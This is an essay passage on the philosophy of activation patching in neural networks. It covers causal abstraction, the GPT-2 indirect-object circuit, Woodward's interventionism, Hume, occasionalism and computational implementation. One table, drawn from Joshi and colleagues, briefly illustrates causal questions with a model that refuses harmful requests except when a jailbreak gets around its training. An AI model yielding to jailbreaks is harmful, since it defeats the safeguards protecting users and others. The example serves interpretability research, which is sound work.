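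This example also shows which effect a patch measures. Geiger and colleagues distinguish three effects of changing an input from $b$ to $s$, following a method from statistics called mediation analysis. In the notation used above, they are:

$$\text{Total} = Y(s) - Y(b)$$
$$\text{Indirect} = F(c(s), r(b)) - Y(b)$$
$$\text{Direct} = F(c(b), r(s)) - Y(b)$$

The patch measures the indirect effect, which passes through the patched component. Here the total effect is 0, but the indirect effect through $h_1$ and $h_2$ is 0.01. The direct effect, which passes through the other two units, is also 0.01. So patching a component can change the output even when changing the input does not, and the indirect and direct effects need not add up to the total. A normalised effect would be undefined here because its denominator, the difference between the two unpatched outputs, is 0.

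### Matching a network with a simpler causal model

A person could do the same task with three comparisons. Let $B_1$ be 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, let $B_2$ do the same for the second pair, and let $C$ be 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. These comparisons form a causal model with far fewer parts than the network. On the base input, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 0, so $C$ is 1. If we set $B_1$ to 1 and keep $B_2$ at 0, $C$ becomes 0, just as the network's answer changed to "false" after the patch.

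To say that the simple model describes the network, we need a translation between them. Geiger and colleagues match $B_1$ with the pair $h_1, h_2$ and $B_2$ with the pair $h_3, h_4$. Two equal activations translate as 1 and two unequal ones as 0, while a $Y$ of 0 translates as a $C$ of 1. The second layer has no counterpart in the simple model. The simple model $H$ is a causal abstraction of the network $L$ if, for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers,

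$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after the intervention, $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the simple model's variables, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. We must get the same answer whether we patch the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the patch and run the simple model.

This condition is much stricter than requiring the two to agree on ordinary inputs. A network that had memorised the right answer to each of the 16 possible inputs would agree with the simple model on all of them, but might have no activations that behaved like $B_1$ and $B_2$ when patched. However, the condition does not require the translation to cover a run in which a researcher sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 1, because no input makes them positive at the same time.

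Few trained networks match a simple model perfectly, so researchers often report interchange-intervention accuracy. An interchange intervention sets part of a model to the value it would have on another input. In a neural network, this is an activation patch. The accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output. If the two inputs are always identical, the patches change nothing, and the accuracy measures only how often the network and the simple model give the same output for the same input.

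The small network has 16 possible inputs and therefore 256 combinations of base and source. If we patch $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, the network agrees with the simple model on all 256, an accuracy of 100%. Suppose a researcher wrongly matched $B_1$ with $h_1$ alone. That unit is 0 when the first pair is 0, 1, even though its two values differ. The network would then agree with the simple model on only 176 combinations, or about 69%. Patching a component with no influence on the output would score 50%, so an accuracy figure means little without this baseline.

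In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues built a larger version of the network by hand, for pairs of shapes instead of 0s and 1s. It agreed with the simple model on all of its interchange interventions, including more than half a million that used two sources at once. In a network trained on the task, no grouping of neurons matched $B_1$ and $B_2$, but the simple model did fit once they rotated the space of activations so that each variable corresponded to directions involving many neurons. A good match doesn't rule out other simple models, which might fit the same network equally well.

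### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported one of the first large patching studies of a language model. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model had to supply the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

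Across 100,000 examples, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's by an average of 3.56, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but that probability averaged only 49% because other words could also come next. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of its prompts right.

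Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output at the last word with its contribution from a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. No name appeared twice in that version, so it had no single right answer. They repeated this over many sentences and measured the average change in the logit difference.

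Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the first number gives the layer and the second the head) sharply reduced the logit difference. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 sharply increased it, which means that these two heads normally shift the output away from the right answer.

The patches showed that the first three heads mattered, but not what they did. To find out, Wang and colleagues measured the weight each head gave to earlier words and found an average of 0.59 on the right name. They also calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name and nothing else. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads "name movers" because the heads seem to copy a name to the output.

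The researchers used path patching again to find which heads influence where the name movers attend. They identified four heads that read from the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from that name. Repeating this process, they found a circuit of 26 heads. They describe the circuit as finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the remaining one.

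To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of everything outside it with an average taken over the three-name sentences. This average preserves the fact that a name appears at a certain place but erases which name it is. The circuit still carried out most of the task, but it failed the hardest of their tests. Also, when the researchers removed the name movers, some heads outside the main route took over.

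Their account covers only the attention heads. They never patched the layers of neurons, although the model could no longer do the task when they removed every such layer except the first. The patches are good evidence that particular heads make a difference on these sentences. The three-step description goes further and also relies on the attention weights and the copying test.

### Intermediate concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

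Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to form hypotheses about what Claude 3.5 Haiku was doing. An attribution graph partly traces how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The researchers then tested these hypotheses by altering the features, as when they swapped "Texas" for "California".

The proposal amounts to a simple causal model with three variables, in which the city determines the state and the state determines the capital. With the Dallas prompt as the base and the Oakland prompt as the source, the causal model predicts "Sacramento", which is the answer Claude 3.5 Haiku gave. This is better evidence than suppressing "Texas" alone would have provided, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of California.

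The result is harder to quantify than Wang and colleagues' results. The researchers chose how strongly to activate "California", so the source run doesn't fix a scale on which 1 means complete replacement. A change in the model's top answer is also an all-or-nothing result. It doesn't measure how far "Austin" fell, and it can't be used to determine whether a weaker intervention would have brought "Sacramento" close to the top. To estimate an interchange-intervention accuracy for the three-variable model, a researcher would have to run the swap systematically over many cities and states, at a strength fixed in advance.

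### What a patching result states

Zhang and Nanda tested how much patching results depend on the way the experimenter sets up the corrupted run. One method replaces a key name with a similar one, and another adds random noise to the model's numerical representation of that name. They used both methods on 500 of the sentences about Mary and John. They patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

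When the measure was the probability of the right answer, replacing the name detected one of the three name movers and three of the four heads that steer them. Adding noise detected none of the name movers and two of the steering heads. When the measure was the logit difference, each method detected one name mover and three steering heads. All the detected heads belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but patching one head at a time would have missed much of it.

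Zhang and Nanda found a larger discrepancy in GPT-2 XL, a bigger model of the same family, when they looked for the layers that recall facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Earlier researchers had used noise and found a clear peak around layer 16. Zhang and Nanda got the same peak with noise, but it almost disappeared when they replaced the landmark with another one. The peak effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it does not normally enter, but they do not conclude that the results from noise are false.

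Researchers therefore have to state the inputs, the replacement and the measure when they report a patching result. In the small network, replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ on the input 1, 0, 1, 0 with their values on 0, 0, 0, 0 raised $Y$ from 0 to 0.01. In GPT-2 small, replacing head 9.9's direct contribution on sentences from 15 templates with its contribution on sentences about three unrelated people lowered the average logit difference between two names. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing one group of features and activating another at a chosen strength changed the answer to a prompt about Dallas from "Austin" to "Sacramento". As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt the researcher used.

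## What an intervention shows that a correlation does not

Researchers can study a network's activations without changing them. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from one layer's activations. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a probe on the twelfth layer of a language model that can tell positive reviews from negative ones 92% of the time. This result shows that the layer contains information about sentiment, but the paper warns against the common inference that the model uses that information, because later layers may be unaffected by it.

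Real probes raise the same doubt. Probes on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can identify a word's part of speech more than 97% of the time, and people often conclude that BERT "encodes" parts of speech. Joshi and colleagues cite two experiments that cast doubt on this conclusion. Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and found that probes could learn those too, apparently by memorising them. Elazar and colleagues erased the information that a probe used and measured how much worse the model then predicted words. They found that how easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model's predictions depended on it, which they could only learn by changing the activations.

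### A perfect correlation with no effect

A toy network shows how a probe can be right every time about something the network never uses. Let $X$ be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The network computes two activations, $A$ and $B$, and labels the review positive if $Y$ is 1 and negative if $Y$ is −1:

$$A = 3X, \quad B = X, \quad Y = 0 \cdot A + 2B - 1$$

| Run | $X$ | $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ |
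|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative review | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Positive review, $A$ set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive review, $B$ set to 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

On ordinary inputs, $A$ and the label $Y$ are perfectly correlated. But setting $A$ to 0 leaves $Y$ unchanged, while setting $B$ to 0 reverses it. $A$ and $Y$ are correlated only because both depend on the review.

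The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. If half the reviews are positive, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=3) = 1, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid do(A=3)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The share of positive labels among runs where $A$ happens to be 3 can differ from the share when a researcher sets $A$ to 3 on every run. Philosophers often illustrate this difference with a barometer. Its reading falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both, but pushing the needle down does not start a storm.

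More observations of the same kind need not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry by the philosopher James Woodward, describes two systems of equations that no correlation among the measured variables can tell apart. With numbers filled in, one of them is

$$M = 2X + U, \qquad Y = X + 3M + V$$

where $U$ and $V$ stand for influences that nobody measures. Substituting the equation for $M$ into the one for $Y$ gives the other system:

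$$M = 2X + U, \qquad Y = 7X + W, \qquad W = 3U + V$$

Both systems imply the same pattern of values for $X$, $M$ and $Y$. But if someone raises $M$ by 1 and leaves everything else alone, $Y$ rises by 3 in the first system and stays the same in the second.

In the toy network, we can see that the weight on $A$ is 0. In a language model, an activation can affect the output through so many later calculations that researchers usually have to change the activation and see what happens.

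### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

An experimenter who changes something can still draw the wrong conclusion. Someone who checks the air pressure and then sets the barometer needle to match will find that the needle still predicts storms. A doctor who hands out a useless drug may find that patients recover because they expect to. Woodward therefore requires four things of an intervention on $X$ that is meant to test whether $X$ causes $Y$:

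1. The intervention alone fixes the value of $X$, so that the usual causes of $X$ no longer affect it.
2. The intervention does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, as the patients' expectations do.
3. Nothing that affects $Y$ by a route bypassing $X$ also causes the intervention, as the air pressure does when the experimenter copies it.
4. The intervention leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, except those that lie between $X$ and $Y$.

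On this view, $X$ causes $Y$ in given circumstances if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. A natural event can count as an intervention if it has the right causes and effects, so no human experimenter is required. Woodward also gives no special role to the feeling of making something happen, so Hume's argument that we perceive no power in our own acts of will does not undermine his account.

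The toy network shows why the third condition is necessary. Suppose a researcher sets $A$ to 3 for every positive review and to 0 for every negative one. She has intervened on every run, yet $A$ and $Y$ remain perfectly correlated. To learn whether $A$ affects $Y$, she has to vary $A$ while keeping the review the same, or choose $A$'s value without regard to the review.

A patch on a single activation meets all four conditions fairly easily. The software overwrites the number, and everything that does not depend on it keeps its value from the base run. The conditions are harder to meet when $X$ is a concept. The Louvre and the Colosseum are in different cities, but they are also different kinds of building, a museum and an arena. If a patch from one prompt to the other carries both differences, the kind of building might affect the answer by a route that bypasses the city, and the patch would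 not be a clean intervention on the city. Joshi and colleagues add that the result may partly reflect where the patch came from or how strongly the researcher applied it.

Woodward also distinguishes a total cause from a direct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two routes cancel out. With numbers filled in, the equations are

$$Z = 2X, \qquad Y = -6X + 3Z$$

Suppose raising $X$ by 1 directly lowers $Y$ by 6 but also raises $Z$ by 2, which raises $Y$ by 6. Then no intervention on $X$ alone changes $Y$, so $X$ is not a total cause of $Y$. But if a second intervention holds $Z$ fixed, raising $X$ by 1 lowers $Y$ by 6. Woodward defines $X$ as a direct cause of $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ changes $Y$ while other interventions hold every other variable in the system fixed. Path patching applies the same idea to networks. Whether a cause counts as direct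 depends on which variables the researcher includes, because she can often break a connection into smaller steps.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence that answers a question at one level does not in general answer questions at the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests except when someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its training.

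| Level | Question | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations of this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Whether the layer has any part in refusing |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Whether other parts could do the same, and what happens with new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | What would happen on any other prompt |

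They then tried to measure how often the wording of interpretability papers goes beyond the evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and rated the level of each claim's method and wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims whose method they could rate, 99 (53.5%) used wording that a reader could take as a stronger claim than the method supports. The wording was one level too high for 76 of these, typically because researchers had patched activations and then written about "the circuit". It was two levels too high for the other 23, as when researchers trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" something.

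The 53.5% figure depends a good deal on how the raters read particular words. They counted "may encode" as "encodes" and took "the circuit" to mean the only circuit, though authors may mean the one they found. Twelve claims went too far only because of such conventional phrases, and the figure falls to 47.0% if they are excused.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, originally rated the claims under human supervision, and the team checked 43 of the claims against the papers. In a second rating, seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, rated all the claims from one fixed set of instructions. Claude Opus 4.5's figure this time was 41.9%. The seven models' agreement about the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which was below the threshold of 0.6 the team had set in advance.

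It is also doubtful that "encodes" makes a counterfactual claim. A checklist in the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which a probe could support. The study is stronger evidence that researchers lack a shared vocabulary than that half of them overclaim. Joshi and colleagues say that their study does not show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

### Running the same input twice

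Joshi and colleagues classify activation patching as evidence about interventions and say it usually does not reach the counterfactual level. They imagine a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have answered if its fifth layer had held the activation from a prompt about the Colosseum. Pearl answers such questions in three steps. He infers the outside factors in this case from what actually happened, changes the variable in question, and calculates the result with those factors unchanged. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching performs only the second step, because the other two require a model of how the hidden variables interact.

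This is a serious obstacle in medicine. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, another 100 take a placebo, and half of each group recover. The drug may have done nothing, or it may have cured 20 patients who would have stayed ill and harmed 20 who would have recovered. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nobody belongs to both groups. Giving a patient the other treatment later doesn't help, since by then the patient's condition has changed.

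A neural network can process the same input again from the same starting point. Since the network has no internal randomness, the input is the only outside factor. Pearl's first step is therefore trivial, because the researcher already has the prompt. For his second step she replaces the fifth layer's activation, and for his third she lets the network finish the calculation. If the network answers "Rome", it would have answered "Rome" on that prompt with that activation.

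If a patch on 100 prompts leaves the number of right answers at 50, she can therefore list every prompt on which the answer changed. In symbols, with $Y_{A \leftarrow a}(x)$ for the output on input $x$ when she sets $A$ to $a$,

$$P(Y=y \mid do(A=a)) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[Y_{A \leftarrow a}(x) = y]$$

The bracket is 1 if the patched run on $x$ gives $y$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the result at the intervention level is an average of counterfactual results for single inputs. A researcher who patches a network has to compute each of these results before averaging them, whereas doctors get only the average from a trial.

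A chatbot usually picks each word at random, according to the probabilities that the model computes. This random draw is a second outside factor, so the researcher has to reuse the same draw or compare the probabilities instead of the chosen words.

Joshi and colleagues are not wholly consistent about whether patching counts as counterfactual reasoning. They ask what in the model's state, other than the recorded activations, made it answer "Paris", but the prompt and the weights completely determine that state. Their instructions to the raters place patching on a single prompt at the counterfactual level, yet they list when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as an open question. In a deterministic network, the two coincide for a fully specified activation whenever the researcher patches the prompt she is asking about.

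A patch can establish that the output on a particular prompt would have been different with a particular replacement. But "if the Texas features had been absent" could describe several replacements. A researcher could set the features to zero, set them to their average, or also switch on the California features, and each choice gives a different counterfactual. It is harder still to establish what the model would have answered if it had not represented Texas at all, because that requires a view about which activations represent Texas and what should stay the same when they change. Joshi and colleagues are right that running the patch is not enough here.

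### The Humean reply

A follower of Hume can accept all of this. The researcher patches the network, and then the answer changes. When she repeats the experiment, she sees the same sequence of events again but observes no connection between them.

Even the counterfactual about a single run relies on such a pattern. The researcher runs the prompt once without the patch and once with it, and treats the second run as showing what would have happened in the first with the patch. This assumes that the computer applied the same functions both times. She has good reason to assume this, since the same input has always given the same output before, but Hume would call this one more regularity.

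The Humean can also explain the difference between a correlation and an intervention without mentioning powers. In all four runs of the toy network, $Y$ is 1 when $B$ is 1 and −1 when $B$ is 0. The pattern linking $A$ to $Y$ holds in the two ordinary runs but fails in the two altered ones. On this view, an intervention produces cases that ordinary inputs never would, and so shows which regularities hold under a wider range of conditions.

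This reply is correct, but it changes what "only a regularity" means. A passive observer would see $A$ and $B$ accompany $Y$ with equal regularity. If the Humean's regularities also include what happens when someone overrides $A$, they contain the information that the probe missed.

### From tested prompts to untested ones

Hume also asked what justifies us in expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Past success cannot justify this, because we can rely on it only if we already assume that resemblance.

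A researcher can test a small enough network on every possible input. The network that compares two pairs of inputs, for example, has only 256 combinations of base and source. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. Any general claim about it covers far more prompts than anyone has tested, and some such claims have failed. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which researchers edited a model and the change disappeared when they reworded the prompt.

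*Certified Interventional Fidelity* shows how far statistics can help. The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions her claim is about. She then draws tests at random from both and gives each a score between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is the true average over everything she declared, and $\hat\theta$ is the average over $n$ tests, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

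With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.03. The formula is valid only if she fixes the number of tests in advance. The paper also gives methods that stay valid if she keeps checking the results and stops when she likes. The best of them is much more precise when the scores vary little.

One of its experiments used GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. The score was the patch's normalised effect, clipped to between 0 and 1. Patching a circuit of 13 heads scored 0.972 on average over 2,000 tests, and the sharper method put the true average at 0.966 or more with 95% confidence. That method needed only 357 tests to establish an average of at least 0.95.

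This guarantee concerns an average. A circuit that restored the whole logit difference on 97% of sentences and none of it on the other 3% would still average 0.97. The guarantee also covers only the declared sentences, so it would not apply to a differently worded task.

The result also depends on which interventions are used. In another experiment, the researcher removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and tested whether the smaller network still behaved like the original. Each test replaced the values of some remaining units with their values on another image. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

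Statistics can justify generalizing from a random sample to the population the researcher drew it from. Hume's question still applies when she extends the result to prompts from outside that population. The network's weights stay the same, so the future can't differ from the past in that respect, but people keep writing new kinds of prompts.

### The occasionalist reply

Al-Ghazali argued that observation shows only that burning occurs with fire, not that fire causes it. An occasionalist could likewise say that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer "Sacramento" appears with the California features, but something else produces both.

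*Occasionalism in a Contemporary Context* (Kutach and Koca 2020) develops a version of this doctrine that does not need God. It starts from a deterministic law, a mathematical function from an event to what happens at some other place and time. Kutach and Koca move this law out of nature, whereas we would ordinarily say that the event and the law together determine the result. In the religious version, God wills that whenever he wills the event, he also wills the result that the function assigns to it. In the secular version, some deeper level of reality takes God's place. They point out that physicists sometimes sketch theories in which space, time and everything in them derive from something more basic that follows a deterministic law. Events in space and time would then never produce one another.

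This version fits every patching result. Let $s$ be the network's state just after the patch, and let $F(s)$ be the output that the remaining layers compute. Someone who believes in production thinks that the state $s$ produces the output $F(s)$. The occasionalist thinks that the deeper level produces $s$ and then, following its rule, produces $F(s)$. They predict the same output for every patch, including patches that nobody has tried, so the results cannot favour either of them:

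$$\frac{P(\text{production} \mid \text{results})}{P(\text{occasion} \mid \text{results})} = \frac{P(\text{production})}{P(\text{occasion})}$$

The occasionalist regards the experimenter's act as one more natural event, and so has no reason to expect the rule to fail for states that only an experimenter would create.

Counterfactuals are a greater difficulty for occasionalism. Kutach and Koca think that every remotely plausible account of them relies on laws of nature, which occasionalists do not accept as a basic feature of the natural world. The occasionalist must explain what makes it true that the model would have answered "Austin" without the swap. One option they mention is that counterfactuals depend on God's will. If God's habits also determine what he would have done in other circumstances, they can ground counterfactuals in place of laws. The deeper level's rule could do the same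 in the secular version. The occasionalist can then accept all the counterfactuals that patching supports.

Interventions may even be useful to an occasionalist. Kutach and Koca describe an observer who sees a flash of light before every clap of thunder and concludes that the flash causes the thunder. In fact, an electrical discharge causes both. Occasionalists think that all supposed causes in nature are like the flash, but they still need to explain why the discharge, rather than the flash, is the occasion for the thunder. Kutach and Koca complain that no occasionalist has worked this out in detail. Woodward's test would pick out the discharge, because preventing it prevents the thunder, while blocking the light leaves the thunder unchanged. By the same test, $B$ rather than $A$ is the occasion for $Y$ in the toy network.

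### Interventionism as a method

Woodward can grant both replies. In *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism* (2014), he defends his account as a contribution to the methods of science rather than a theory of what causation ultimately is. We ask whether $A$ or $B$ causes $Y$ because we want to know what to change, and a Humean, an occasionalist and a believer in powers should all tell us to change $B$.

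If Woodward's test gives the same result whether or not activations produce outputs, a researcher cannot cite a successful test as evidence that they do. She can say that an activation causes the output in Woodward's sense, but if she says that it literally brings about the output, she claims more than the test supports.

Critics have also called the account circular. To intervene on $X$ is to cause a change in $X$, and all four of Woodward's conditions mention causes or effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that no such account can define causation in noncausal terms, but replies that the conditions never mention whether $X$ causes $Y$. An experimenter can therefore use what she already knows about the intervention to learn something new about $X$ and $Y$.

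This answers the charge that the experiment assumes its conclusion. Patching is a particularly good case because the researcher can check many of the conditions directly. She can check that the patched activation has the value she chose, and that the activations that do not depend on it match those from the base run. She still relies on the causal belief that her code changed the number in memory and did nothing else that matters.

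A sceptic who doubts all causal knowledge will not accept that starting point, and interventionism cannot build causal knowledge from nothing. *Metaphysics of Causation* surveys the main accounts, including rivals based on regularities, powers and processes, and concludes that none of them completely reduces causation to something else.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to explain counterfactuals without presupposing causes. To decide what would have happened if an event had been different, he considers the possible worlds where it was different and asks what happens in those most like our own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most similar worlds are those that first avoid large, widespread violations of our laws, then match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and only then avoid small, local violations. The closest world is therefore usually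 one where history is the same as ours until a "small miracle" changes the event, after which the laws apply as before. Lewis took the laws to be the regularities that belong to the simplest and most informative summary of everything that happens, so his account doesn't rely on any necessary connection.

In the ordinary run, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". On Lewis's account, in the closest world where its California features were active instead of its Texas features, everything is the same up to the layer with those features, a small miracle changes them, and the later layers compute as usual. The researchers' swap creates nearly the same situation by ordinary means. Woodward notes this likeness between interventions and Lewis's miracles, and suggests that it explains why Lewis's account works as well as it does.

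The two accounts can still differ on what a single experiment establishes. On Lewis's account, if two things both happen, it is automatically true that if the one happened, the other would. In one run, the researchers switched on the California features at their chosen strength and the model answered "Sacramento". Lewis would therefore accept that, in that run, if the California features were active at a strength within some range that includes the chosen one, the answer would be "Sacramento". On Woodward's reading, this is true only if every strength in the range gives that answer, which one swap does not show.

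On either account, an experiment that does not reveal production can still establish more than that one kind of event regularly follows another, contrary to what Hume's followers might argue. In the toy network, $A$ regularly accompanies $Y$ but makes no difference to it, while $B$ does make a difference. A researcher can discover this without perceiving a power or a necessary connection. Even after every possible patch, the occasionalist and the believer in powers could still disagree about whether $B$ also produces $Y$.

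## Whether a network's equations supply a necessary connection

Hume thought that if we perceived a power, we could predict its effect before we had ever seen a similar case. Nobody can do this with billiard balls, but it seems easy with a neural network. Anyone who has the weights, the base input and the replacement can calculate the patched output in advance. We calculated the patched output of 0.01 by hand in the network that compares two pairs of inputs, without any experience of earlier patches. Any other answer would have been a mistake in arithmetic.

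Working out an intervention's effect from a network's equations looks like a case that Hume said never occurs, in which we learn an effect "by the mere dint of thought and reasoning". Whether it is one depends on whether "the network" means a mathematical function, a program that computes the function, or a physical run of the program on a chip.

### Relations of ideas and matters of fact

In *Sceptical Doubts Concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume divides everything we can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. One of his examples of a relation of ideas is that three times five equals half of thirty. We can discover this just by thinking, it would be true even if there were nothing to count, and denying it leads to a contradiction. It is a matter of fact that the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who denies this is probably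 wrong but does not contradict herself, so we cannot prove it by reasoning alone.

Hume counts all knowledge of causes and effects as knowledge of matters of fact. He argues that an effect is a different event from its cause, so we cannot discover it by examining the cause alone. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, we can conceive of both stopping dead, or of the first bouncing straight back. Even Adam, with perfect powers of reasoning, could not have worked out from the clearness of water that it would drown him. Hume adds that people readily admit this when an effect depends on "intricate machinery", as it does in a computer chip.

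### The function, the program and the run

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output. Which output it pairs with which input is a relation of ideas. But a function has no intermediate steps, so there is nothing in it to patch. Suppose we want twice the sum of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. One program adds and then doubles, while another doubles and then adds:

$$s = a + b, \quad Y = 2s$$
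$$p = 2a, \quad q = 2b, \quad Y = p + q$$

Both programs compute the same function, but only the first has an $s$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, replacing $s$ with 7 makes the first program return 14. Asking what the second program would return after the same replacement has no meaning.

Activation patching is therefore about programs, or about their computation graphs, which show where each step gets its inputs. The result of a patch to a graph is still a relation of ideas. If $Y = 2s$ and $s = 7$, then $Y = 14$, and it would be a contradiction to say that $Y$ is 15.

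A chip running the network stores each number as a pattern of electrical charges, and new patterns follow old ones. It is a matter of fact that the pattern for 14 will follow the pattern for 7. We can conceive of the chip overheating and producing 13 instead, or nothing.

The word "program" can mean either the instructions or what a machine does when it follows them. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that hopes of proving programs correct rest on this ambiguity. We can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but we cannot prove in the same way that a physical machine will behave as the algorithm requires. Engineers do prove that circuit designs add correctly, but these proofs don't cover the chips made from the designs. Engineers also cannot test every case, since a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs,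 which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second.

Hume considered how mathematics applies to machines. Experience teaches us that the force of a moving body depends on its mass and velocity. An engineer can then use geometry to calculate how a machine could raise a great weight with a small force. The geometry is certain, but it is no help without the law of motion, which no amount of abstract reasoning could have discovered. Similarly, when we use arithmetic to predict what a chip will do, we rely on having learned from experience that such chips do arithmetic.

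### When the chip departs from the arithmetic

In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it got some divisions wrong, something nobody could have learned from arithmetic. For example, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374.

A working chip can also fail just once. Stray radiation sometimes flips a bit in a computer's memory. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit of 0.5 turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. If that number were an activation, the model's output could become nonsense, even though the weights and the prompt had not changed.

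Chips also depart from exact arithmetic when nothing is wrong with them, because they keep only a limited number of digits. Imagine a chip that rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \rightarrow 100 + 0.4 \rightarrow 100$$
$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \rightarrow 100 + 0.8 \rightarrow 101$$

Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects their results. That order can depend on the batch size, the number of prompts processed together, because the software may divide up the sums differently. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits depending on how many others are processed with it. Usually this makes no visible difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, the model's first choice may change, and so may everything it writes afterwards.

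Rounding also follows exact rules, so if we write the rounding and the order of addition into the equations, we can again calculate the output with certainty. But we still have to learn from experience whether a particular chip follows these equations and which order of addition it used on a given run.

The same input with the same patch always gives the same output in the program, but physical runs may give only approximately the same output unless the researcher also controls the order of operations. If she runs the base prompt alone and the patched prompts in a batch of 64, part of the difference between their outputs may come from rounding. She can estimate this part by running the unpatched base prompt both alone and in a batch of 64. Rounding differences are normally far smaller than the effects that researchers report, but they could account for a very small effect.

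### A connection that is necessary by definition

If a chip implements a program and is in the state that corresponds to $s = 7$, it will produce the output 14. This statement about physical runs sounds like a necessary connection, but the meaning of "implements" guarantees that it is true.

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, says that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Whenever the computation prescribes a step from one state to another, the physical state corresponding to the first "reliably causes" the physical state corresponding to the second. If the chip reached the state for 7 and then produced 13, we would say that it had failed to implement the program on that occasion. The necessity comes from the definition of implementation, just as the necessity in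 Malebranche's claim that an all-powerful will cannot fail comes from the definition of "all-powerful".

Whether a chip implements a program is a matter of fact, but that fact covers far more than we observe. Chalmers considers a computation with 1,000 parts, each of which can take ten values, giving $10^{1000}$ possible states. To implement it, a system must be such that it would take the right next step from every one of these states, including those that never occur. The philosopher John Searle had argued that even a wall implements a word processor if we interpret its states cleverly enough, and Chalmers replies that almost nothing would satisfy so many conditions by chance. But nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of them, so we infer the rest from the chip's design and past behaviour.

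Chalmers also requires only reliable causation, which is weaker than necessity. A chip that makes one error in a billion billion operations still reliably causes its next state. He does not say what causing is, so followers of Hume and Suárez can both accept his definition. A follower of Hume can take "reliably causes" to mean a regularity that holds in many conditions, whereas a follower of Suárez would say that the chip exercises a power.

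### Whether a patch is an experiment or a calculation

If the weights already determine what a patch will do, running the patch may seem to be only a way of calculating the result. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab write that neural networks give us "ground-truth knowledge of the causal relationships between all their components". There is also a formal reason to think so, since a computation graph is the same mathematical object as a deterministic causal model without loops, and patching the graph is intervening on that model.

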